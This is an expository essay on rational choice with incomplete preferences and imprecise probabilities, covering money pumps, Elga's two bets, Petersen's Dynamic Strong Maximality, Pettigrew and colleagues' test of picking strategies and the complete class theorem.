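Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" is not transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield thinks this view would probably lead to scepticism about practical reasoning. He suggests instead that rational agents may regard some options as incommensurate, and may reasonably keep the status quo when choosing between them.

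The same defence may apply to some behaviour that economists usually consider a mistake. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) gives a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences and applies it to the sunk cost effect, among other apparent anomalies. Suppose someone has paid 0.5 for Bet+ and refuses to exchange it for Keep because she has already paid for it. Having paid is no reason to think Bet+ is better than Keep. But refusing stops the seller from leading her back to Bet, so the habit can be useful even if her stated reason for it is poor.

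### Tossing a coin at each step

An agent could instead pick at random whenever it has no preference. The economist Eric Danan shows in *Randomization vs. selection* (2010) that an agent that systematically randomises between noncomparable options may make a series of choices that loses money. It can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options.

In the example, an agent that decides each free exchange by tossing a fair coin pays 0.5 for Bet+, then has an even chance of swapping it for Keep and, if it does, an even chance of swapping Keep for Bet. It ends with Bet+ minus 0.5 half the time, Keep minus 0.5 a quarter of the time, and Bet minus 0.5 a quarter of the time. Only the last outcome is worse than what it started with at every probability of H. But the seller can repeat each free offer until the agent accepts, which takes an average of two attempts per offer, and then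 charge another 0.5 for Bet+.

Danan's result supports having a fixed way of choosing, but some fixed ways still lead to losses. An agent with the priors in the example chooses deliberately at every step, yet it is certain to suffer a loss that the coin-tosser has only a one-in-four chance of suffering in one round. To avoid such a loss, the agent needs to keep what it has or follow a ranking consistent with dominance.

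Danan also finds that randomising leaves the agent no worse off than selecting when it is indifferent between the options. Similarly, Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, finds that an agent never ends up with an inferior option by exchanging options between which it is indifferent, but can end up worse off by making exchanges without any preference judgement. If the agent were indifferent between Keep and Bet, it would prefer Bet+ to Keep. Once it had bought Bet+, it would refuse Keep however it broke ties, and the seller could go no further. Treating a preferential gap as a tie is therefore a mistake that can lose the agent money.

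### Elga's two bets

Mandler's argument shows that an agent can avoid ending up worse off than it started, but an agent can also do badly by staying where it is. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses such a case to argue that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise probabilities.

Bet A wins 15 if H happens and loses 10 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H doesn't happen and loses 10 if it does. The agent knows in advance that it will receive an offer of A and, immediately afterwards, an offer of B. It also knows that it will learn nothing about H in between. (Elga makes the offers in the opposite order and uses a range from 0.1 to 0.8, but the argument works in the same way with the range from 0.3 to 0.7.)

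| Final position | Expected utility if H has probability p | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 25p − 10 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| B only | 15 − 25p | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an agent is offered bet A, which wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise, and then bet B, which loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. An agent that declines by default refuses A because A does not dominate having nothing, then refuses B for the same reason. It ends with nothing, although accepting both would have given it 5 whether or not H is true. An agent with a single probability for H can't make this mistake. It accepts A if that probability is above 0.4 and B if it is below 0.6, so it always accepts at least one.

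Looking ahead doesn't help the agent that declines by default. If it accepted A, it would later decline B, because the certain 5 from both bets doesn't dominate A alone, which is worth 7.5 at the top of the range. The agent therefore expects to end with A if it accepts the first offer and with nothing if it declines. Neither dominates, so it declines. An agent that maximises its worst case does better with the same foresight. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdraws Elga's earlier claim that such an agent could refuse both bets. After accepting A, the agent would accept B as well, because 5 is better than a worst case of −2.5, and after refusing A, it would refuse B. Its first choice is therefore between a certain 5 and nothing, so it accepts A. Elga adds that this rule has drawbacks elsewhere, since it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid learning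 something relevant.

Accepting by default would work for Elga's bets but fail with others. If each bet instead wins 10 or loses 15, it is worth between −7.5 and 2.5, so having nothing doesn't dominate either bet. An agent that accepts by default takes both and loses 5 for certain. Declining by default avoids this loss but gives up the sure gain from Elga's bets.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of his bets. He admits he has no further argument for it and asks the reader to imagine the case vividly. Isaac Levi accepts that a rational agent may reject both. He sees no obligation to use the same probability function for two separate decisions, and thinks such an obligation would make people's probability judgements too rigid over time. Elga also quotes the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld, who had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward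 as someone who would refuse to bet either for or against an event at odds of 1:2, and who replied that he was sure cowards may be rational.

Elga's premise seems right for an agent that knows both offers are coming. An agent that refuses A and is then surprised by B has never turned down a certain gain. Even when the agent knows about both offers, the premise shows only that it should not refuse both bets, and it may be able to avoid doing so without a precise probability. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong.

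### Committing to a ranking in advance

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, makes a more general argument about missed gains. It concerns agents like the pizza-sharing committee, which won't swap either of two options for the other when they have no preference between the two. Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. The preferences over Bet+, Bet and Keep are an example.

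In the simplest case, the agent holds Bet and knows that it can exchange Bet for Keep and then Keep for Bet+. It cannot exchange Bet for Bet+ directly. An agent that trades only for options it prefers refuses Keep and stays with Bet, even though it could have had Bet+, which is better than Bet by 1 whatever happens.

Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that will start with either Bet or Keep, each with a probability of 1/2. If it starts with Bet, someone will offer it Keep, and if it starts with Keep, someone will offer it Bet+. If the agent refuses both offers, it ends with Bet half the time and Keep half the time. If it commits in advance to accept both, it ends with Keep half the time and Bet+ half the time. Committing leaves the probability of Keep unchanged and replaces a 1/2 probability of Bet with a 1/2 probability of Bet+, an expected gain of 0.5 whatever the probability of H.

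If the two starting points are not equally likely, the agent may have to randomise. Suppose it starts with Bet a quarter of the time and with Keep the rest of the time. Accepting every offer would leave it with Keep only a quarter of the time, which is worse than refusing every offer if H has a probability of 0.3. Instead, it can commit to always accept Keep and to accept Bet+ a third of the time. It then has Keep three quarters of the time, as before, and Bet+ instead of Bet the other quarter, for a gain of 0.25. In the pizza example, the committee members do the same with a contract. John gives up his veto on some exchanges and David on others, with probabilities that leave the expected amount of anchovy unchanged while pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom.

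Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. An agent that has them can gain by committing itself to further rankings, and this incentive disappears only when a utility function can describe its choices. They present the argument as intuitive, not fully rigorous, and discuss several gaps in it. For example, the committee plans ahead when it signs the contract but ignores the future when it trades, and its members must agree about how often each offer will come.

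The need to agree about the offers is a serious limitation for an agent with a credal set. Suppose it knows only that its probability of starting with Bet lies between 1/4 and 1/2. The contract that works for 1/4 has the agent accept Keep three times as readily as Bet+, and the one for 1/2 has it accept both equally readily. No pair of acceptance probabilities is better than refusing both offers under every function in the set. The argument is therefore strong against agents that are imprecise only about H, and much weaker against agents that are equally unsure what offers they will meet.

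The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an agent can avoid this kind of loss without completing its preferences by following what he calls the Caprice Rule. The rule forbids a sequence of trades if the agent prefers the result of another available sequence. An agent that holds Bet and sees that it can trade for Keep and then for Bet+ will accept Keep. It may then stop or go on to Bet+, since it has no preference between Keep and Bet+. When no such sequence is available, it can still choose either Bet or Keep. Thornley points out that the agent has to recognise the whole sequence of trades before making the first one. The Caprice Rule also requires the agent to give up something for an option it doesn't prefer, which the status-quo rule forbids.

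### Choosing plans instead of acts

Thornley's agent avoids the loss because it compares whole sequences. An agent that follows the highest-prior rule can do the same by first excluding every plan that another plan dominates, then choosing the remaining plan with the highest prior.

Elga's case has four plans. Accepting both bets dominates refusing both, so the agent excludes refusing both and keeps the other three. Suppose that at each step refusing has a prior of 0.8 and accepting has a prior of 0.2, and that a plan's prior is the product of the priors of its steps.

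| Plan | Prior | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Decline both | 0.64 | No |
| Accept A only | 0.16 | Yes |
| Accept B only | 0.16 | Yes |
| Accept both | 0.04 | Yes |

The agent no longer refuses both bets, but the rule doesn't determine which one it accepts. Changing the prior of declining by one percentage point at the second step would break the tie between these opposite bets on H. If that prior were 0.79, accepting only B would have a prior of 0.168 and accepting only A would have 0.158, so the agent would accept only B.

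The plan that guarantees 5 has the lowest prior because it contains the most acceptances. An agent with a strong habit of caution therefore ends up with a single risky bet, even though accepting a second bet would have guaranteed a gain. An agent chooses the guaranteed gain only if accepting has the higher prior at each step.

A commenter in a 2026 online discussion of Elga's paper suggested accepting the first bet, A, which could serve as a tie-break. An agent that refuses A without being sure it will accept the second bet, B, risks refusing both and getting nothing, and accepting A removes that risk. On this view, the agent may decline A if it is the only offer, but should accept it if B will follow. Accepting A is safer than accepting only B because it doesn't depend on the agent keeping to a plan.

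Choosing by plan also stops the seller's scheme. Over the three offers, the agent can end with Bet, Bet+ minus 0.5, Keep minus 0.5 or Bet minus 0.5. Bet+ minus 0.5 dominates Bet and Bet minus 0.5, so two plans remain. The plan that ends with Keep minus 0.5 has the higher prior, so the agent accepts the first two offers and declines the third.

When the third offer arrives, however, the agent holds Keep and could switch to Bet. Neither dominates the other, and Bet has the higher prior. If the agent applies the highest-prior rule afresh instead of carrying out its plan, it accepts the offer and loses 0.5.

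Elga argues that nothing could require it to do so. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has imprecise beliefs about rain. In one situation she has already refused the first bet, and in another she was never offered it. Her beliefs and the consequences of the second bet are the same in both situations, so Elga thinks the same choices must be rational in both. If breaking a plan distresses her, then she cares about something besides money. If it doesn't, Elga finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

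Elga also rejects the idea that Sally's refusal should change her beliefs. Suppose that refusing A narrowed an agent's probability range for H from 0.3–0.7 to 0.3–0.4. B would then be worth at least 5, so the agent would have a good reason to accept it. But the agent would have changed its opinion about H without any evidence. Elga compares this to becoming confident that it will rain because one has put on a poncho. The idea is even less attractive for an agent that refused A out of habit, since its habits are not evidence about H.

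Elga's objection is strong against the claim that Sally is required to keep her plan, but weaker against a proposal about defaults. After refusing A, an agent with imprecise beliefs has no preference between accepting and refusing B, so it needs some way to pick, and keeping to its plan is no worse by its own standards. The plan can also serve as the status quo, as in one of Bewley's accounts. An agent that starts with an undominated plan and treats it as the default will accept B after refusing A, and will refuse Bet in the seller's third offer, so it avoids both the loss and the missed gain. Elga could still reply that he asked what a rational agent may do, and that an agent that abandoned the plan would break no requirement at any single step.

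### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In August 2023 Sami Petersen proposed a requirement that builds this memory into the decision rule. He calls it Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is permissible at a given point in a sequence if it meets two conditions:

- The plan survives a comparison with the other plans still available. The agent discards every plan that it likes strictly less than another, and then every plan that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
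- No other plan that survived such a comparison was strictly better than it at an earlier point in the sequence.

In the examples here, dominance is transitive and the second half of the first condition excludes nothing extra. The second condition does exclude further options. At the seller's third offer, neither Keep minus 0.5 nor Bet minus 0.5 dominates the other. But Bet+ minus 0.5 was available at the start and dominates Bet minus 0.5, so the agent must refuse Bet. Similarly, after an agent has refused Elga's first bet, neither accepting B nor refusing it dominates the other. But accepting both bets was available at the start and was better than accepting neither, so the agent must accept B.

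Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when its preferences merely permit it to. If there is no uncertainty about the results of its choices, even an agent that ignores the future is unexploitable, provided its preferences meet a consistency condition weaker than transitivity. The seller's scheme doesn't compel the agent to accept a loss, because the second and third exchanges are permissible but not required. To be opportunistic, the agent has to look ahead, and Petersen proves that Dynamic Strong Maximality is then enough.

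Petersen proves this for several ways of planning. A naive planner picks a permissible plan and reconsiders at every step. It is safe under certainty, and also under uncertainty if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses backward induction, working back from the last choice to the first, doesn't need that restriction. But it does need the comparison with earlier plans, because Petersen shows that the first condition alone can leave it with a missed gain. He considers the result immediate for a resolute agent, which picks a plan and follows it whatever happens.

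Petersen assumes precise beliefs throughout, so the gaps in his agents' preferences come from their values. His results under certainty still apply to Keep, Bet and Bet+ and to Elga's bets, because they require only a consistent ordering of the final positions, and the agent learns nothing about H between its choices. Extending the results to an agent with a credal set that receives evidence about H between choices would require a further argument.

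Dynamic Strong Maximality can permit several plans, and the highest-prior rule can then choose among them. Petersen proves that a plan is permissible later in a sequence exactly when it was permissible earlier. So if the agent attaches a fixed prior to each final position and no two priors are equal, the permissible plan with the highest prior at the start still has the highest prior at every later step. If the menus were separate, Bet would become permissible again once Bet+ was gone, but within one sequence Bet stays impermissible because the agent remembers that Bet+ was available.

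### Whether fixing a plan completes the preferences

Petersen defended Thornley's suggestion to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down. Wentworth replied that Petersen's agent doesn't keep its gaps in any useful sense. Their discussion was mainly about what it means to have no preference between two options.

In Wentworth's account, an agent with no preference between two options won't trade either for the other, while in Petersen's it may choose either one arbitrarily. This difference matters a lot when the agent is equally likely to start with Bet or Keep. Before it knows which it will start with, it has four plans.

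| Plan | Result | Range of expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Bet or Keep | 8 to 12 |
| Accept both offers | Keep or Bet+ | 8.5 to 12.5 |
| Accept Keep, refuse Bet+ | Keep | 10 |
| Refuse Keep, accept Bet+ | Bet or Bet+ | 6.5 to 14.5 |

Accepting both offers is better than refusing both by 0.5 at every probability of H. No other plan is dominated, so Petersen's rule permits the remaining three. The rule excludes refusing both, the only plan that refuses to trade in either direction, which is what Wentworth means by having no preference. Each of the three permissible plans follows some complete ranking of Keep, Bet and Bet+.

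Repeated choices might gradually shrink an agent's set of permissible options until it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the structure of its decisions or has beliefs about it, because every plan that was permissible at the start stays permissible until the agent chooses against it. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

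Wentworth answered that the agent would then somehow pick a plan at the start and, from then on, behave as though it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. It didn't matter for his purposes that a different plan was permissible. He wanted an agent that would refuse to spend resources on switching between two options, in either direction, and he asked whether Petersen's agent would behave this way. Petersen replied that behaviour rarely reveals preferences so clearly. An agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B might take A+ the next time, so an observer who inferred a preference for B could wrongly predict its next choice.

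Petersen and Wentworth were partly answering different questions. Petersen is right that a permissible set with several members is different from a complete ranking, and that his rule preserves the set. But Wentworth is also right that an agent following one plan may never do what he wanted a gap to explain. They did not reach agreement, and Petersen said he had not yet worked out how his rule would affect an agent that also met Thornley's other requirements.

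The case is harder for Petersen when options appear that the agent had never considered, because an agent that has to remember options from separate decisions may then have fewer choices open to it. He proves that this can't happen if the new decisions involve only options the agent has already considered. When new options do appear, he proves a limit on how far its choices can narrow, which depends on the number of groups of mutually comparable options. If the agent can compare options within each group but not across groups, it may always pick freely between the best options of different groups, however many choices it faces.

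Wentworth's description is more accurate for an agent that completes its rule with a default. Petersen's reply assumes that the agent can choose differently next time, but an agent with a fixed prior over plans will choose the same way whenever it faces the same sequence. Suppose a seller offers Elga's pair of bets twice, both times on the same proposition H. The agent's prior gives declining each bet a probability of 0.8, and it breaks ties in favour of the earliest acceptance. Accepting all four bets would guarantee 10. The agent instead accepts A both times and B neither time, for an expected value anywhere from −5 to 15. Someone who thought H had a probability above 0.6 would place the same bets, although the agent's own probability for H still ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

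## Whether the policy must match an expected-utility maximiser

Once a default has settled every choice, an observer can check whether any expected-utility maximiser would have chosen the same way. A single choice usually passes this test. Someone who gave H a probability of 0.4 would also take Keep over Bet+. A whole policy may fail it, because one choice may make sense only if H is likely and another only if H is unlikely. A policy that fails may also be defective by the agent's own standards. In one argument for this, the agent applies its decision rule to its own way of picking. Another argument relies on a statistical theorem from the 1940s.

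### Judging a way of picking in advance

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025, *Theory and Decision*) applies decision rules to picking strategies instead of actions. Its example is an investor who leaves instructions for her stockbroker without knowing which investments will be on offer. Her instructions are a picking strategy because they select one action from every menu that might come up. For a given menu and state of the world, the strategy's value is the utility of the action it selects. So the investor needs beliefs about the menus as well as about the world. Given those beliefs, she can treat picking strategies as actions on one large menu and use her ordinary decision rule to find out which are permissible.

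In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) explains what this test adds to arguments about sequences of offers. If a seller can profit from an agent, the agent's rule does badly in that situation, but it might make up for this by doing well in others. Weighing situations against each other requires a decision rule, and Pettigrew avoids begging the question by using the rule being judged. The test also works when the agent faces only one decision, so one cannot defend the rule by saying that the losses fall on different "selves" at different times.

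Pettigrew (2025), in the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, distinguishes two ways a rule can fail this test. A rule is strongly self-undermining if it excludes every picking strategy that follows it, and weakly self-undermining if it excludes some of them. Expected-utility maximisation is neither, provided the agent's choices don't affect the state of the world. Pettigrew (2023) concluded that nearly all rules for imprecise beliefs undermine themselves, but Pettigrew (2025) is milder about maximality and E-admissibility. Each permits some of the strategies that follow it but often excludes others, which can include the always-default strategy.

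### A default that does worse than never taking it

Pettigrew and colleagues don't discuss defaults, but a small change to one of their examples shows how a default can fail. An agent will face one of two menus, each with probability 1/2. Both include a default that pays 10 for certain. The first also has a gamble that pays 21 if X is false, and the second has a gamble that pays 21 if X is true. Otherwise the gambles pay nothing. The agent's probability for X ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and learning which menu it has doesn't change these probabilities.

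The gamble has an expected utility between 8.4 and 12.6 on either menu, so the default and the gamble are both permissible. If the default has the highest prior, the agent takes it from both menus. The table shows each strategy's average payoff over the two menus.

| Picking strategy | Average if X | Average if not X | Range of expected utility | Best if the probability of X is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
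| Always take the default | 10 | 10 | 10 | Never best |
| Default on the first menu only | 15.5 | 5 | 9.2 to 11.3 | Above 11/21 |
| Default on the second menu only | 5 | 15.5 | 9.2 to 11.3 | Below 10/21 |
| Never take the default | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | Between 10/21 and 11/21 |

Never taking the default is better than always taking it by 0.5, whether or not X holds, so even maximality, the more permissive of the two rules, excludes the strategy of always taking the default. Before the agent knows which menu it will get, it should be willing to give up almost 0.5 to have someone else gamble on its behalf. But once the agent knows the menu, maximality permits the default again.

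An expected-utility maximiser takes the default from the first menu only if its probability for X is at least 11/21, and from the second only if that probability is at most 10/21. No single probability meets both conditions. In the original example the gambles pay 20, so both thresholds are 1/2, and a maximiser who gives X a probability of 1/2 could take the default from both menus.

Comparing the agent's choices across menus doesn't reveal this fault, because the agent follows one complete ranking with the default at the top. The ranking also satisfies dominance, since none of the three actions dominates another. But an expected-utility maximiser could not have this ranking. An even chance of getting one gamble or the other is worth 10.5 at any probability of X, so at least one of the gambles must be worth more than the default's 10.

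The rule of choosing the option with the best worst case does worse on this test. It requires the default on both menus, because 10 is more than 8.4, but applied to whole strategies it ranks never taking the default higher, so it rules out the only strategy that follows it on each menu. Pettigrew and colleagues show the same problem with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn, where the choices that the rule requires average £5 whichever ball is drawn and the opposite choices average £6. Minimising the largest possible regret happens to pass in the two-menu example. The default could fall short of the gamble by 2.6 in expectation, while the gamble could fall short of the default by only 1.6, so an agent that follows this rule and does not randomise will take the gamble on both menus.

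### What E-admissibility requires

The general result for E-admissibility assumes what Pettigrew and colleagues call complete independence, which means that every function in the agent's credal set treats the state of the world and the menu as independent. Under this assumption, E-admissibility permits a picking strategy if and only if there is one function in the credal set for which the strategy almost surely maximises expected utility. "Almost surely" means that the menus on which the strategy does not maximise expected utility have a total probability of zero.

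A strategy is E-admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one joint probability function over states and menus. If the menu is independent of the state, the strategy's expected utility under that function is an average over the menus, so it is as high as possible only if the strategy makes the best choice on every menu with nonzero probability. If the menu is evidence about the state, a similar result holds after the agent updates its beliefs on the menu.

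This doesn't make any particular default impermissible. If the credal set over states and menus includes suitable combinations, every action that E-admissibility permits on a menu is part of some picking strategy that it also permits. The agent in the example may take the default from the first menu, as long as it would gamble on the second. But E-admissibility does rule out using a different probability function for each choice.

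Randomising has the same fault as always taking the default, but it is milder. An agent that tosses a fair coin on either menu averages 10.25 whether or not X holds, which is less than the 10.5 from always gambling. A biased coin doesn't help either. Any coin that gives both actions a chance on both menus is best only for an agent indifferent on both, which is impossible because indifference requires a probability for X of 11/21 on the first menu and 10/21 on the second. The same is true of an agent that doesn't toss a coin but has a precise probability for which action it will pick.

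Choosing a probability function at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the agent tosses a coin in advance and then acts on a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6 for X. Before the toss, it still has an even chance of taking the default from each menu, so it again averages 10.25. After the toss, it has a strategy that E-admissibility permits. So the agent does best by its own standards if it chooses a strategy without using a lottery.

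E-admissibility permits some coin tosses. An agent that is certain to face only Keep and Bet may toss a coin, because its credal set includes the probability 0.5, which makes the two equally good. If the set contained only 0.3 and 0.7, then under each probability one of the actions would have higher expected utility than the toss, and E-admissibility would exclude tossing even on that one menu.

### What maximality requires

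Maximality excludes a strategy only if a single alternative is better under every function, so the corresponding result needs more assumptions. The state and the menu must still be independent. The agent must also have one precise probability distribution over the menus it may face. For any probability function over states, that distribution must give a total probability of zero to the menus on which two or more actions tie for highest expected utility. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that under these conditions maximality, too, permits only strategies that almost surely maximise expected utility for a single probability function. Maximality then also excludes randomising over all the permissible actions if, whichever function the agent chooses, the permissible sets often contain actions that aren't best under it.

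Suppose an agent will be offered a ticket that pays 10 if H happens, at an unknown price, with all prices between 0 and 10 equally likely. Whatever probability the agent gives H, only one price makes it indifferent, and that price has a probability of zero. If the agent instead has a range of probabilities for H, from 0.3 to 0.7, maximality requires it to buy below 3 and decline above 7, and permits either choice in between. Tossing a coin at the prices in between is worth 0.2 less on average than buying whenever the price is below 5, whatever the probability of H. Pettigrew gives the general version of this case, in which acting on the midpoint of the range has higher expected utility than tossing a coin according to every probability function in the range.

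The two-menu example doesn't satisfy the condition about ties, since a person who gives X a probability of exactly 10/21 is indifferent on the second menu. The example doesn't need that condition, because never taking the default directly dominates always taking it. But this dominance depends on how probable each menu is. If the first menu has a probability of 0.3 and X has a probability of 0.4, never taking the default is worth 9.66, while always taking it is worth 10. With those menu probabilities, no strategy that avoids randomising dominates always taking the default, so maximality permits it.

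An agent that may randomise can still do better at those odds. If it always gambles on the first menu and gambles half the time on the second, it gains at least 0.22 over always taking the default at every probability from 0.4 to 0.6. This fits the general result, because someone with a probability of 10/21 would be content to choose this way. Pettigrew and colleagues note that their result no longer needs the special conditions on the distribution over menus when the agent can mix its strategies freely.

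Whether the agent has precise odds for the menus matters more. Suppose it knows only that the first menu has a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Then no strategy, randomised or not, is better than always taking the default under every probability function, so maximality permits always taking the default. E-admissibility still excludes that strategy, because under every combination of probabilities some gamble is better than the default. An agent that follows maximality can therefore defend its default on the grounds that it is unsure which menu it will face. But this defence fails if the agent later learns the odds, and Pettigrew and colleagues find it troubling that such information could force an agent to give up its way of picking.

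### When the highest-prior rule passes

The highest-prior rule passes both versions of the test if a single function in the credal set makes all its picks best, except those on menus that have no chance of arising. In the two-menu example, the rule fails only if the default has a higher prior than both gambles. If one or both gambles have a higher prior than the default, the agent follows one of the other three strategies, each of which is best for some probability in the agent's range.

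A cautious default can also match an expected-utility maximiser if all the offers are on the same side of a question. An agent that declines tickets on H by default buys only when the price is below 3, as would someone who gave H a probability of 0.3. But suppose the tickets are equally likely to be on H or against it. If the agent still declines by default, it buys either kind only below 3, so it acts as if H had a probability of 0.3 for tickets on H and 0.7 for tickets against it. It gains 1.05 on average, as would an agent that buys by default, whereas buying either kind below 5 would gain 1.25, whatever the probability of H. The agent could match a maximiser by declining tickets on H by default and buying tickets against H by default, since both choices fit a probability of 0.3.

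So the default must consistently favour one answer to the uncertain question. Habits of caution usually don't, because they make the agent avoid bets on both sides. A prior that ranked actions by their expected utility under one function in the credal set would always meet this requirement, but then the agent would just be maximising expected utility.

The prior that produced a cycle among Keep, Bet and Bet+ also fails. If the agent is equally likely to face each of the three pairs, it has a one-third chance each of picking Bet, Bet+ and Keep. Reversing its picks on the two pairs that include Keep would give it a one-third chance of Keep and a two-thirds chance of Bet+. This replaces a one-third chance of Bet with a one-third chance of Bet+, an average gain of 1/3 however the bets turn out.

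Whether the status-quo rule passes depends on what the agent holds when each menu arrives. The rule fails if the agent always starts with the certain 10, because the agent then always keeps the 10, but it passes if the agent starts with the gamble each time and so keeps the gamble.

### The complete class theorem

Kaarel's original case against maximality relied on the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. By this theorem, if there are finitely many states of the world and the agent can randomise among its policies, a policy maximises expected utility for some probability function if and only if no other policy yields more utility in every state.

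One direction of the theorem is easy. If another policy yields more in every state, it has higher expected utility whatever the probabilities are, so the first policy can't be best under any of them. For the other direction, we can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states. Because mixing is allowed, the available policies fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. The points better than a given policy in every state form another. If no available policy is among them, the regions don't overlap and a flat boundary can separate them. The slope of this boundary gives each state a weight. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights are probabilities under which the given policy is best.

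In the two-menu example, always taking the default yields 10 in both states, and never taking it yields 10.5 in both. So no probability of X, even one outside the agent's range, makes always taking the default the best policy. Pettigrew and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem that doesn't assume mixing, and they derive their result on maximality from it. This version assumes that for every probability function some available option is best, and that the payoffs of the best options vary continuously with the probabilities. The condition about ties ensures this continuity.

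### What the theorem shows about permissive rules

In *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, the 2024 discussion that also produced the highest-prior rule, Kaarel used the theorem to argue against policies that no expected-utility maximiser would follow. Some ways of acting on maximality produce such policies, and the theorem implies that they leave the agent with less in every state than it could have had. Kaarel knew of no comparable argument in favour of imprecise probabilities and maximality.

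DiGiovanni replied that an agent can follow maximality and still have a policy that some expected-utility maximiser would follow. The theorem also doesn't establish which probabilities the agent should use, or that only one set would do. The agent's policy may turn out to match an expected-utility maximiser's, but that doesn't help it choose a policy beforehand, when different probabilities lead to different choices. DiGiovanni thinks avoiding policies that do worse in every state can be one of the further principles an agent uses to narrow its permissible set.

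Kaarel partly agreed. Any policy that maximises expected utility for a function in the credal set is also consistent with maximality, and Kaarel would drop this objection if DiGiovanni specified a rule fully enough to guarantee such a policy. But Kaarel expected the most straightforward ways of filling in the details to produce policies that DiGiovanni himself would consider inferior. The two-menu example supports this expectation, because Kaarel's own suggestion, a highest-prior rule, produces such a policy when it favours the certain 10.

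They also disagreed about whether other rules for imprecise beliefs match expected-utility maximisation. DiGiovanni claimed that choosing by the best worst case or the smallest regret matches maximising expected utility for some probability function in the credal set, assuming that the set includes all mixtures of its members and that the agent may randomise. Kaarel thought this was right for a single choice but not for preferences or policies, and proposed a game that would reveal the difference, in which chance selects a pair of actions and the agent then chooses between them. The game has the same structure as the test that Pettigrew and colleagues use. In the two-menu example, the worst-case rule takes the default each time. That choice fits a probability of 0.6 for X on the first menu and 0.4 on the second, but no probability fits both choices, as Kaarel expected.

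Each of them seems right about a different question. The theorem gives a good reason to reject a policy that yields less than another in every state, whatever the agent believes. It gives no reason to adopt a precise belief about X, or to prefer any one of the three strategies that remain once the agent rejects always taking the default. Kaarel thought it also gives people some reason to organise their thinking around coherent probabilities and expected values, but admitted that the connection is messy and that no real person could literally do this.

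### Whether planning rules reproduce expected-utility maximisation

Thornley and Petersen's planning rules stop an agent from accepting a sure loss or missing a sure gain. Kaarel was fairly sure that these rules amount to an instruction to act consistently with being an expected-utility maximiser. If so, an agent that follows them would behave like an expected-utility maximiser and differ from one only psychologically.

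The claim is largely right if the agent can randomise over its plans and judges them all from the start. In that case, the theorem implies that a plan maximises expected utility under some probability function if no other plan does better in every state. The claim can fail if the agent can't randomise. When there is only one choice to make, there are no earlier options to take into account, so a rule such as Dynamic Strong Maximality permits whatever maximality permits. In Troffaes's coin example, that includes the safe 2.35, which isn't the best option at any probability of heads.

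The payoffs in these examples are already in units of utility. An expected-utility maximiser with a different utility function might choose the 2.35, for instance because extra money matters less and less to her, but giving the agent that function would change its values instead of explaining its choice. If an observer may choose the utility function as well as the probabilities, almost any single choice fits expected-utility maximisation, so calling the agent an expected-utility maximiser would be nearly uninformative.

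Even where the claim holds, matching some expected-utility maximiser is a weaker requirement than being one. In the two-menu example, it leaves the agent with three strategies, and the agent could use a default to choose among them. But if its habit of caution is equally strong on both menus, the two strategies that take the default from exactly one menu are tied, as happened with Elga's bets. The agent has avoided the inferior policy but still needs a way to decide which menu's default to give up.

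### Whether to coordinate choices that never meet

Pettigrew and colleagues raise a doubt about their own test. The agent in their example will face only one of the two menus, so it is coordinating an actual choice with one it would have made in other circumstances, rather than coordinating its choices over time. They acknowledge that one might see no value in this.

The doubt has some force. In Elga's case the agent is offered both bets, and accepting them gets it 5 for certain. In the two-menu example, an agent that never takes the default gets either 21 or nothing, and 10.5 is the average over a chance event that has already happened by the time it picks. Suppose the agent gets the first menu and takes the certain 10. Whether it has followed an inferior strategy depends entirely on what it would have done with the second menu, which it will never see, so an observer can't tell from its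 only choice.

Coordination has more obvious value when the situation repeats. If the agent faces a hundred such menus, each drawn at random and all concerning the same X, always taking the default brings in 1,000, while never taking it brings in about 1,050 whether or not X holds. Someone who writes one set of instructions for many stockbrokers is in a similar position, because some of the brokers will face each menu.

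Even in a one-off case, the agent's own standards favour coordination before it knows the menu, because it accepts that each menu has a probability of 1/2 and that a strategy is better if it is better under every function. To reject this result, the agent has to deny that it should judge strategies from that earlier point of view. That denial is reasonable for someone who just picks when a menu arrives, but harder to defend for someone who adopts the highest-prior rule, since the rule was meant to turn permissible sets into a policy, and judging a policy means looking at all the menus it covers.

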